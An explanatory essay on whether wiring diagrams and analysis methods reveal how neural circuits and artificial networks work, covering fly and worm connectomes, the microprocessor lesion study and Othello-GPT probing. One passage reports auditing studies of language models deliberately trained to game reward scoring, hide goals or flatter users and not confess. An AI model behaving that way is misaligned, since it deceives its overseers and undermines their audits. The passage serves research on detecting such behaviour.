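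Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe the overlap between peptide links and the wiring as modest, because only about 5 per cent of peptide links run between neurons that also share a synapse. But those 1,522 pairs make up about two thirds of the roughly 2,300 pairs that have synapses. Peptides could therefore change how cells respond across most of the connections that White's team drew.

These signals are possible but have not been observed. A neuron that switches on the gene for a peptide may release the peptide only when the worm is hungry, for example, or may never release it. Gene activity is a proxy for signalling, much as a visible synapse is a proxy for influence, and neither shows which signals or synapses the worm is using at a given moment.

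### The same rhythm from different circuits

Even measuring the strength of every connection in a circuit might give a misleading picture, as the lobster's stomach shows. A small group of neurons there produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three types of cell repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order to work the muscles that filter food.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, each with its own mix of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. These working circuits varied widely. A synapse could be weak in one and strong in another, as long as other properties compensated. Later simulations gave similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), the neurons fired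 in the same order in every model circuit in a set, yet seven of the circuits' 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

An observer who records only the rhythm therefore can't work back to the settings. Predicting the rhythm from a wiring diagram is just as unreliable, because the diagram fixes few of the numbers that determine what the circuit does. The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) has three cells, each with nine types of membrane current, and seven synapses between them, which makes 34 strengths in total. A microscopist could find the seven synapses but would learn almost nothing about the 27 currents, and the rhythm is more sensitive to changes in the currents than in the synapses.

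Averaging across animals is a normal way to reduce noise, but it can produce a circuit that no animal has. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its connection strengths multiply to 1. One animal has strengths of 4 and 0.25, and another has 0.25 and 4. The average is 2.125 for each connection, and these multiply to about 4.5, so the averaged circuit would not work. This calls for caution about any single "typical" worm, including one assembled from several bodies or from 113 sets of recordings.

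Interventions can help because two circuits that look identical when left alone may respond differently to them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that injecting current into one cell of a rhythmic circuit shifts the timing of the others by amounts that depend on the strengths of the connections.

### What wiring can predict

The best evidence for wiring diagrams comes from animals in which researchers could supplement the map with other information. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections in total. The model has only 734 free parameters, because the pathways repeat the same small circuit across the eye and the team assumed that neurons of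 one type behave alike. They set these parameters by training the model to estimate movement in video clips, without using any recordings from a fly.

The researchers trained 50 models and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Physiologists had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or darkening light, and the ten models together predicted all 32 correctly. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion.

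Control models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still did well on responses to brightening and darkening, but failed on the direction of motion. Models trained on the task but given only which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly. So to predict responses to direction, researchers needed both the wiring diagram and a correct idea of what the circuit is for. They had that idea because vision scientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. Nobody can yet state the task of most of the worm's neurons, or of most of the human cortex, that precisely.

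Recording a few neurons may substitute for knowing the task. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks that had the same wiring but different cell properties. They treated one network as the real brain and adjusted the other to imitate it. When the second network learned only to reproduce the first one's output, its internal activity could be quite different. When it also had to match recordings from a small subset of neurons, it predicted the activity of the rest. The number of recorded neurons needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the network's size. Without the shared wiring, matching the recorded neurons did little to predict the others.

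That is a good argument for making connectomes, but it assumes that the map includes every important connection and the equations for each cell are about right. The worm results cast doubt on the first assumption. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using the wiring as an initial guess about which neurons affect each other, then stimulating neurons to measure how strongly they do.

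Researchers can also use a wiring diagram to decide what to test. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections in the fly's visual system to predict that six little-known cell types respond to the orientation of edges. Experimenters can check this prediction by recording from those cells.

Researchers have so far mapped only fragments of mammalian brains at this level of detail. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published data from about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The team recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons as the mouse watched videos, then traced the tissue with electron microscopes and found about half a billion synapses. Neurons with similar visual preferences were more likely to be connected, even after the researchers allowed for how close the neurons' fibres ran to each other. The recordings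 don't show whether neurons respond alike because they are connected, or became connected because they responded alike, as Hebb's rule predicts. Many of the fibres in the block also come from neurons outside it, whose activity nobody recorded.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) reports that artificial networks based on this wiring outperform unconstrained ones on decision tasks. This suggests the wiring is useful to engineers, but better task performance doesn't show that the networks can predict what the mouse's neurons do.

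### Simulated flies in 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It explains that the team joined a published model of the fly brain to Lappalainen's visual model and a published simulation of the body. A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord controlled the body, through links the team chose by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual system was running, but its activity, which the post calls "decorative", had little effect on behaviour.

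Critics asked how much the brain contributed. Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that the result was not a full copy of a fly. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests of success before anyone makes such claims.

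Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues illustrated the objection in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The peer reviewers liked the warning but noticed that the team had left out a baseline too. The team suggested that a randomly connected network would do equally well but had not tried one. A reviewer also pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm.

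Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues included that baseline in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, using cell properties from an earlier model and no training. In a virtual body, the network reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. A rewired version, in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners, reached 18 per cent.

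The measured wiring clearly mattered, because it turned a smell into a strong signal to approach, but it did less of the navigating than those figures suggest. A rule written by the team worked out which side the odour was stronger on and turned the fly accordingly. The simulated brain supplied a single number that set how strongly the fly approached. In a smaller arena with three sources, the fly reached an average of 0.1 of them with the rewired network. When Minnick and colleagues replaced that network's number with a constant close to the normal value, the fly reached 2.55.

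Their tests outside the body are more informative. The team set success criteria in advance and stimulated 15 pathways with known roles, of which seven passed. Neurons that detect an approaching object excited the giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump, but not in the rewired network. However, the giant fibre did not excite the motor neuron for the jump, because in a real fly that link is largely electrical and the map contains only chemical synapses. The pathway worked once the team added the missing connection by hand.

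The simulation's response to smell was wrong in a different way. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the simulation, it activated 68 per cent, and they kept firing after the input stopped, like the self-exciting neuron whose synapses are too strong. Reducing one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength brought the activity into a realistic range. The team could not have worked out this correction from the wiring diagram. They knew what range was realistic because physiologists had already recorded from the Kenyon cells of living flies.

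## Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Minnick's team could check their simulation against recordings from living flies. Researchers who analyse brain recordings rarely have known answers to check their conclusions against, but they can test their methods on a microprocessor, which engineers designed and fully understand. A method that fails there might still work on brains, but researchers could not assume that it does.

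### A biologist's radio

Yuri Lazebnik applied this reasoning to cell biology in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied how cells die, and was puzzled that his field seemed to understand less as it gathered more facts. He remembered a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio.

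In Lazebnik's story, the biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without the long metal aerial and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that play without the aerial but need a graphite rod. They argue until somebody notices a switch that determines which of the two a radio uses. Their catalogue of parts lets them replace a burnt component, but not fix a radio whose parts are intact but wrongly tuned, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a formal, quantitative notation like an engineer's circuit diagram.

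Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, objects that biologists can edit a genome as programmers edit software, without understanding the whole organism in depth. This objection is fair if the aim is to repair or improve something, but it does not explain the mechanism.

### Three games on a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of Lazebnik's experiment on a computer chip. They used the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon of several chips and worked out how the processor's 3,510 switching transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated this circuit running the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. Nobody played the games,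 because the simulation was too slow and lacked the controls, but they could record every transistor at every step without noise.

Electrical engineers explain the chip in layers. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into control signals and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers. Small temporary stores called registers hold the numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them using adders made of logic gates. Each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead towards this description.

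Jonas and Kording began with the chip's wiring. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had already presented a method that sorts cells into types by their connections and positions, and had tried it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. One of the resulting types consisted of transistors that store a bit in time with the chip's clock. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. They counted this as a success in 2014 because a computer architect would recognize the types, but in 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive" and far from an explanation of the processor.

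The second verdict seems closer to the truth, because the method only grouped the transistors. To find out what each group did, Jonas and Kording had to consult the original schematics, and neuroscientists have none for a brain. People often expect a connectome to let them both predict a brain's activity and understand how it works, but the chip shows that prediction can come without understanding. Researchers can predict the chip's activity perfectly from its wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor, which they could not do with the worm's diagram. Even with a perfect simulation, though, someone would still have to work out that the chip contains an adder. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) likewise argues that computer models of the brain won't bring real understanding if researchers copy every detail without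 a theory.

### Transistors that stopped only one game

Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time. They forced a transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

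(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip is six years older than Donkey Kong, so none of its transistors were designed specifically for that game. Yet by the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor would count as specific to Donkey Kong if that were the only game that needed it.

A general-purpose transistor can look specialised if damaging it stops only one game from starting. The chip adds binary numbers column by column and carries a 1 when a column overflows. Suppose damage to one transistor fixes the carry from the lowest column at 0. The chip still adds 2 and 1 correctly, because 10 + 01 = 11 needs no carry. But when it adds 3 and 1, it loses the carry from 11 + 01 and gets 10, which is 2. A game that adds 3 and 1 before its first frame may crash, while two games that don't will start normally. The experimenter learns which game needs that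 carry early on, but not what the transistor does, which is the same in every game.

The labels also depend on the choice of games and on the test. With a fourth game, some of the 186 transistors would probably stop two games and lose their apparent speciality. Some of the 1,565 "harmless" ones may be essential after the first frame. Forcing a transistor on is different from removing it, and forcing transistors off might have produced different lists. Imprecise damage, which had limited Lashley's lesions, can't explain these problems. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. Physiologists face the same obstacle because it is very hard to find a task that makes an animal's brain do only one thing.

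### What the recordings showed

To imitate recordings from single neurons, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike. They then plotted each transistor's firing rate in Space Invaders against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightnesses, much as some neurons in the visual system are. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they show directly helped set the brightness, and suspected that the curves reflected different stages of the game.

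The console's design suggests another possible cause. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) explain in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that its graphics chip can't store a whole picture, so the processor has to send it instructions in step with the beam that draws the screen. A transistor that is busy whenever the beam is near the top would then seem to respond to whatever brightness is common there. Brightness would be *decodable* from that transistor, meaning that an observer could recover it from the transistor's activity, whether or not the system uses that activity as information about brightness.

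Jonas and Kording also looked at which of 64 transistors switched on together. Most pairs had almost no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly for the whole group. Physiologists had found the same combination in real neurons. It is less mysterious than it sounds, because weak correlations add up. If n units are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance in how many are active at once is

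1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent units. With 64 units and a ρ of only 0.05, that is about four times. A chip designer would want to know which transistors form a gate, and very different circuits can share these statistics.

Averaging the activity over patches of the chip gave signals like *local field potentials*, the voltages that an electrode picks up from many neurons at once. Each patch had its own rhythms. Signal strength also fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which some neuroscientists interpret as a sign that a brain organises itself close to a tipping point between order and disorder. The chip does not organise itself this way. Its rhythms are by-products of the computation, and a designer could learn little from them about where information goes.

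*Granger causality* addresses that question more directly. It measures whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another, Y, beyond what Y's own past can do:

G = ln(error variance using Y's past / error variance using the past of both)

If adding X reduces the error variance from 1.0 to 0.8, G is 0.22. Jonas and Kording applied a version of this method to five regions. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But they also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An unrecorded signal that reaches X one step later and Y two steps later can create a false link, because X then predicts Y without affecting it.

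*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which treats the experiment as a lesson for AI research, criticizes the methods for never recovering the chip's functional blocks. Granger causality could not have recovered them in this experiment, because Jonas and Kording had placed all five regions inside blocks they already knew. In a brain, researchers would have had to use the method without that knowledge.

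Finally, they analysed all the transistors together using *dimensionality reduction*, which summarises many signals with a few. Their method approximated each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of the same six time courses, with no negative values. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. When they compared the time courses with 25 known signals in the chip, one closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches memory between reading and writing. The chip does use these three signals, but the analysis doesn't show what the chip reads or what it does with it.

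### Whether a chip is a fair test

The work divided neuroscientists before publication. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of those who heard Jonas present it at a workshop said they had once had the same idea, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike chips, brains evolved, respond variably, rewire themselves as they learn and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. A chip also runs software that is separate from its hardware.

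Jonas and Kording accept that they can't generalise freely from chips to brains, but they think most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can change anything in it. This argument is only partly convincing, because a method may rely on something that brains have and the chip lacks. For example, the direction tuning of neurons in the fly's compass reflects what the circuit does, but there was no reason to expect a general-purpose processor to have transistors tuned to brightness.

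Brains may be harder to analyse than a chip because they evolved, and an evolved system can exploit effects that an engineer would have kept out. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, compares Lazebnik's radio with one that nobody designed. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial selection to evolve an oscillating circuit, and some of the winning circuits produced their signal by picking up radio waves from a nearby computer. Redundancy can also make single lesions less informative, because removing a part that matters may have no visible effect.

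Another objection is to the standard Jonas and Kording used. They wanted a hierarchy of modules, but Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording also set no score in advance, so they had to decide for themselves whether a result was satisfying. In response, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) calls for a formal definition of success that covers how a circuit computes its output as well as what the output is.

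The most serious objection is that real scientists do more than apply a list of standard methods. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure reveals little about a whole field that has spent decades developing specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording largely agree that theories matter, and remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. The fly's compass supports Lewicki, but neuroscientists have no theory as specific as the ring attractor for most of the brain.

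The chip experiment therefore can't show that neuroscience's methods fail on brains, but it provides a baseline for some of their results. Tuning curves, regional rhythms and weak correlations between pairs of transistors all appeared in the chip, where the usual interpretations of these patterns are false. The same patterns in a brain are not enough by themselves to support those interpretations.

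### Artificial networks as test subjects

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes trying the methods on artificial neural networks, which are more like brains than a microprocessor is. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the networks learn a task instead of following a design. Networks trained to recognize objects also predict some of the activity in the visual cortex of primates. Lindsay argues that the networks needn't work exactly as a brain does, provided they meet the assumptions of the method being tested. This requirement excludes some methods that Jonas and Kording tried on the chip, because most artificial networks have no rhythms or local field potentials to analyse.

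Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. Researchers who already know the answer may let it guide them and then credit the method, and simple test data favour methods that find simple mechanisms. Artificial brain data illustrate the second risk. *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping* (2023) tests methods that use the effects of brain injuries to infer which areas support which abilities. The correct answer isn't known for real patients, so the team derived 16 artificial areas from published brain-imaging results. Finding these areas is a useful test of a method, but only for brains organised roughly as the team assumed.

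When the right answer is unknown, Lindsay would judge a method by the experiments it leads to. The lowest of her four grades is for a method that returns nothing interpretable. The second is for one that offers an intuition nobody can act on, and the third is for one that suggests a definite experiment. A method earns the top grade only if that experiment comes out as predicted. Her example is a network that identifies handwritten digits in noisy images. If a method correctly separates the network's activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise, deleting the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every outcome, because failed analyses otherwise go unpublished.

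Successful prediction is a weaker test of an explanation than comparison with ground truth, since a wrong explanation can sometimes predict the right result. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the games console in software so that AI researchers could apply *gradient* methods, which explain an output by calculating how much it would change if each input changed slightly. The memory and screen of their version exactly match those of a standard emulator on 64 games.

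In Space Invaders the joystick moves a cannon, but the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is zero, which wrongly suggests that the joystick has no effect. The gradient is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number of pixels, so a very small change in the input doesn't move it. When Maier and colleagues let the position vary smoothly, the gradient was confined to the cannon and correctly distinguished right from left. They knew where to make this correction because they knew how the machine worked. They have not yet compared explanation methods systematically or studied a network that has learned to play.

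### Models with something planted inside

AI researchers can also build a known procedure into a transformer. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its attention head gives equal attention to every position up to the current one and averages a value that is 1 for x and 0 for anything else. For the text "a x b x", the results are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An interpretability method that fails to pick out this head is wrong, and researchers can establish that without judging whether its answer is satisfying.

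Compiled models are unrealistically tidy because most of their weights are zero and each quantity has its own place in the vector, whereas training usually mixes quantities together. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, instead trains a network to carry out a known algorithm. The team assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they repeatedly copied a component's activation from one input's run into another's. They trained the network until this changed its output in the same way that swapping the step's result would change the algorithm's output, and until swapping unassigned components did not affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and the researchers still know which components matter.

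Other researchers plant a behaviour and ask auditors to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a language model they had trained to exploit quirks in the automated scoring used during training, such as supposedly higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The result is encouraging, but the training data contained direct evidence of the planted aim, so we can't tell how much interpretability contributed. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent that could question the model and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the aim in 13 per cent of single investigations. Pooling findings from many investigations raised this to 42 per cent.

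*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. The most useful tools for the auditing agent used other models to write varied prompts. Because these tools test a model's behaviour, an auditor can succeed without learning anything about the mechanism, whereas Tracr and InterpBench test whether the mechanism has been found.

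The auditors' success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. More thorough training against confessing made the audit harder still. A success rate on models given a behaviour in one way may therefore be a poor guide to models given it in another, and perhaps a worse guide to behaviours that nobody planted.

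## Whether a network trained on game moves represents the board

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking is a form of simulation. In his theory, an animal carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, so it can try out alternatives before acting. Craik had no way to look for such a model in a brain. The bump in the fly's compass is a very simple example of one, since its position represents only one angle, the fly's heading.

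Researchers disagree about whether language models contain anything of this kind. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. Critics such as Emily Bender argue that a network can do this by storing a huge number of correlations between words, without representing what the words are about. In 2021 she and her co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots". Others reply that the best way to predict a sequence may be to model the process that produces it. Fluent text is consistent with both views, much as Sternberg's response times are consistent with two kinds of search.

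### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) moved the dispute to the board game Othello, where the "world" is small and researchers know its exact state after every move. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

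The team trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The team gave it neither the board nor the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When the team chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (about a quarter of all possible games), and trained a new network on the rest, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

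To look for the board, Li's team trained probes. They ran the network on many games, saved the activation vector x after a chosen layer at each move, and paired it with the true state of a square. They then adjusted the probe's weights until it predicted that state well, and tested it on data they had held back. The network's own weights stayed fixed throughout. A linear probe calculates

p = softmax(W x)

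where W has three rows of 512 numbers, one row each for black, white and empty. Multiplying W by x gives three scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, give the first label a probability of about 0.79. A non-linear probe does some processing of its own before it scores the labels:

p = softmax(W₁ max(0, W₂ x))

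The table shows the lowest error rate, as a percentage of squares, that Li and colleagues found at any layer. They trained one network on about 110,000 championship games and left another with random weights as a baseline.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. Probes on the untrained network did better than that, so even this network preserves some information about the moves. The non-linear probe could not reconstruct the board accurately from that information, which means that training had added something. But because linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, Li's team concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

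### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but changed the labels. Their linear probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, slightly above the 98.7 per cent of a non-linear probe with the black and white labels.

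Simple algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. Let m be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then

c = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe that can read m and t can only combine them as a m + b t + k. This sum has to be positive for black discs, so it must be positive both when m and t are 1 and when they are −1. Adding those two cases gives 2k > 0. The two cases with white discs give 2k < 0 in the same way, so no linear probe can get all four right. A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units, because

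c = max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1

is correct every time.

This also roughly accounts for the linear probes' error rate with the old labels. Discs occupy about 47 per cent of squares on average. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned colours at random to the others would misclassify half of the occupied squares, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes misclassified between 20 and 25 per cent.

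Li's team was right that the activations represent the board, but their conclusion about the form of that representation depended partly on the labels they had chosen. The non-linear probe had probably converted "mine" to "black" itself. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence for the new labels that doesn't depend on probes. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

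Their own untrained baseline is less helpful because it scored only about 35 per cent, whereas, going by Li's figures, always answering "empty" would score 53 per cent. Li's baseline of roughly 73 per cent is a tougher comparison, and the trained network still scores well above it.

Even the better labels may miss part of the structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for every square ignores that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Researchers can also look for features with sparse autoencoders, which don't require them to choose labels beforehand.

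### Editing the board

The probes show only that the board is decodable. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses it, Li's team changed one square in the network's activations and checked whether its moves changed to match. They adjusted x in small steps,

x → x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board and α sets the size of each step. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on information from before the edit. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves and counted every wrong inclusion and omission.

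The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda's team got similar results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

These edits are the counterpart of the laser experiments on the fly's compass, and they are strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, though it may use other information too. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Nanda's team suggests that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. But editing the board still reduced errors from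 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, so the network seems to use any such shortcut alongside the board.

### Decodable but unused

Most probing work has dealt with ordinary language, where researchers often had no intervention to accompany the probe. One risk is that the probe learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with random labels. In their main example, probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and used it wherever that word appeared. Nothing about grammar can help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the labels word by word. They defined

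selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe does as well as the linear one, and only the control task shows how much it can memorise. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

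That explanation exposes a weakness in the method, because control accuracy then depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that it depends only on the probe, after a probe that had appeared highly selective in other tests scored 74 per cent on a control task. Researchers still use such controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent on a two-way task, as expected from guessing, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent.

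Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on versions of a task that required a property such as verb tense and versions that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, so a network can carry information simply because its input contains it.

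Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing information, as they describe in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). If w is the direction a linear probe relies on, scaled to length one, then

x → x − (w · x) w

deletes everything along it. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could find the property, then measured how much worse the language model became at predicting words. Properties that probes read easily were not necessarily ones the model needed.

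Retraining the probe matters because a network may store the same property twice. Deleting one copy could then leave behaviour unchanged and make the property wrongly appear unused. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports such a check on the Othello board. Linear probes read the board with 99.4 per cent accuracy after one of the middle layers. Once the researchers deleted the two directions that distinguish the three labels for each square, retrained probes scored 33 per cent, no better than guessing. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but a non-linear one could remain.

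### A street map with flyovers

The Othello experiments examine the inside of the network. Other researchers have asked whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary game to show that counting legal moves is a poor test of this. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full.

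Vafa's team therefore tested longer sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, the same continuations should be possible after both, and if they lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. The team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

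| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys, and a probe could usually read the current location from it. But when Vafa's team replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal ones, it completed 69 per cent of journeys, and with 10 per cent replaced it completed 8 per cent. The team also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions, and the map needed flyovers and streets that left intersections in impossible directions. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional errors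 don't explain the result.

The "same state" score is strict. For each pair of routes, the team sampled 30 continuations to which the network gave enough probability after the first route, and the pair failed if any turn in them had a probability of 1 per cent or less after the second. If each continuation independently had a 7 to 8 per cent chance of failing, that would be enough to bring the score down to 0.10. The detour test is more convincing because it measures something a driver would notice. A network trained only on shortest routes had never seen a wrong turn, but anyone with a usable map could recover from one.

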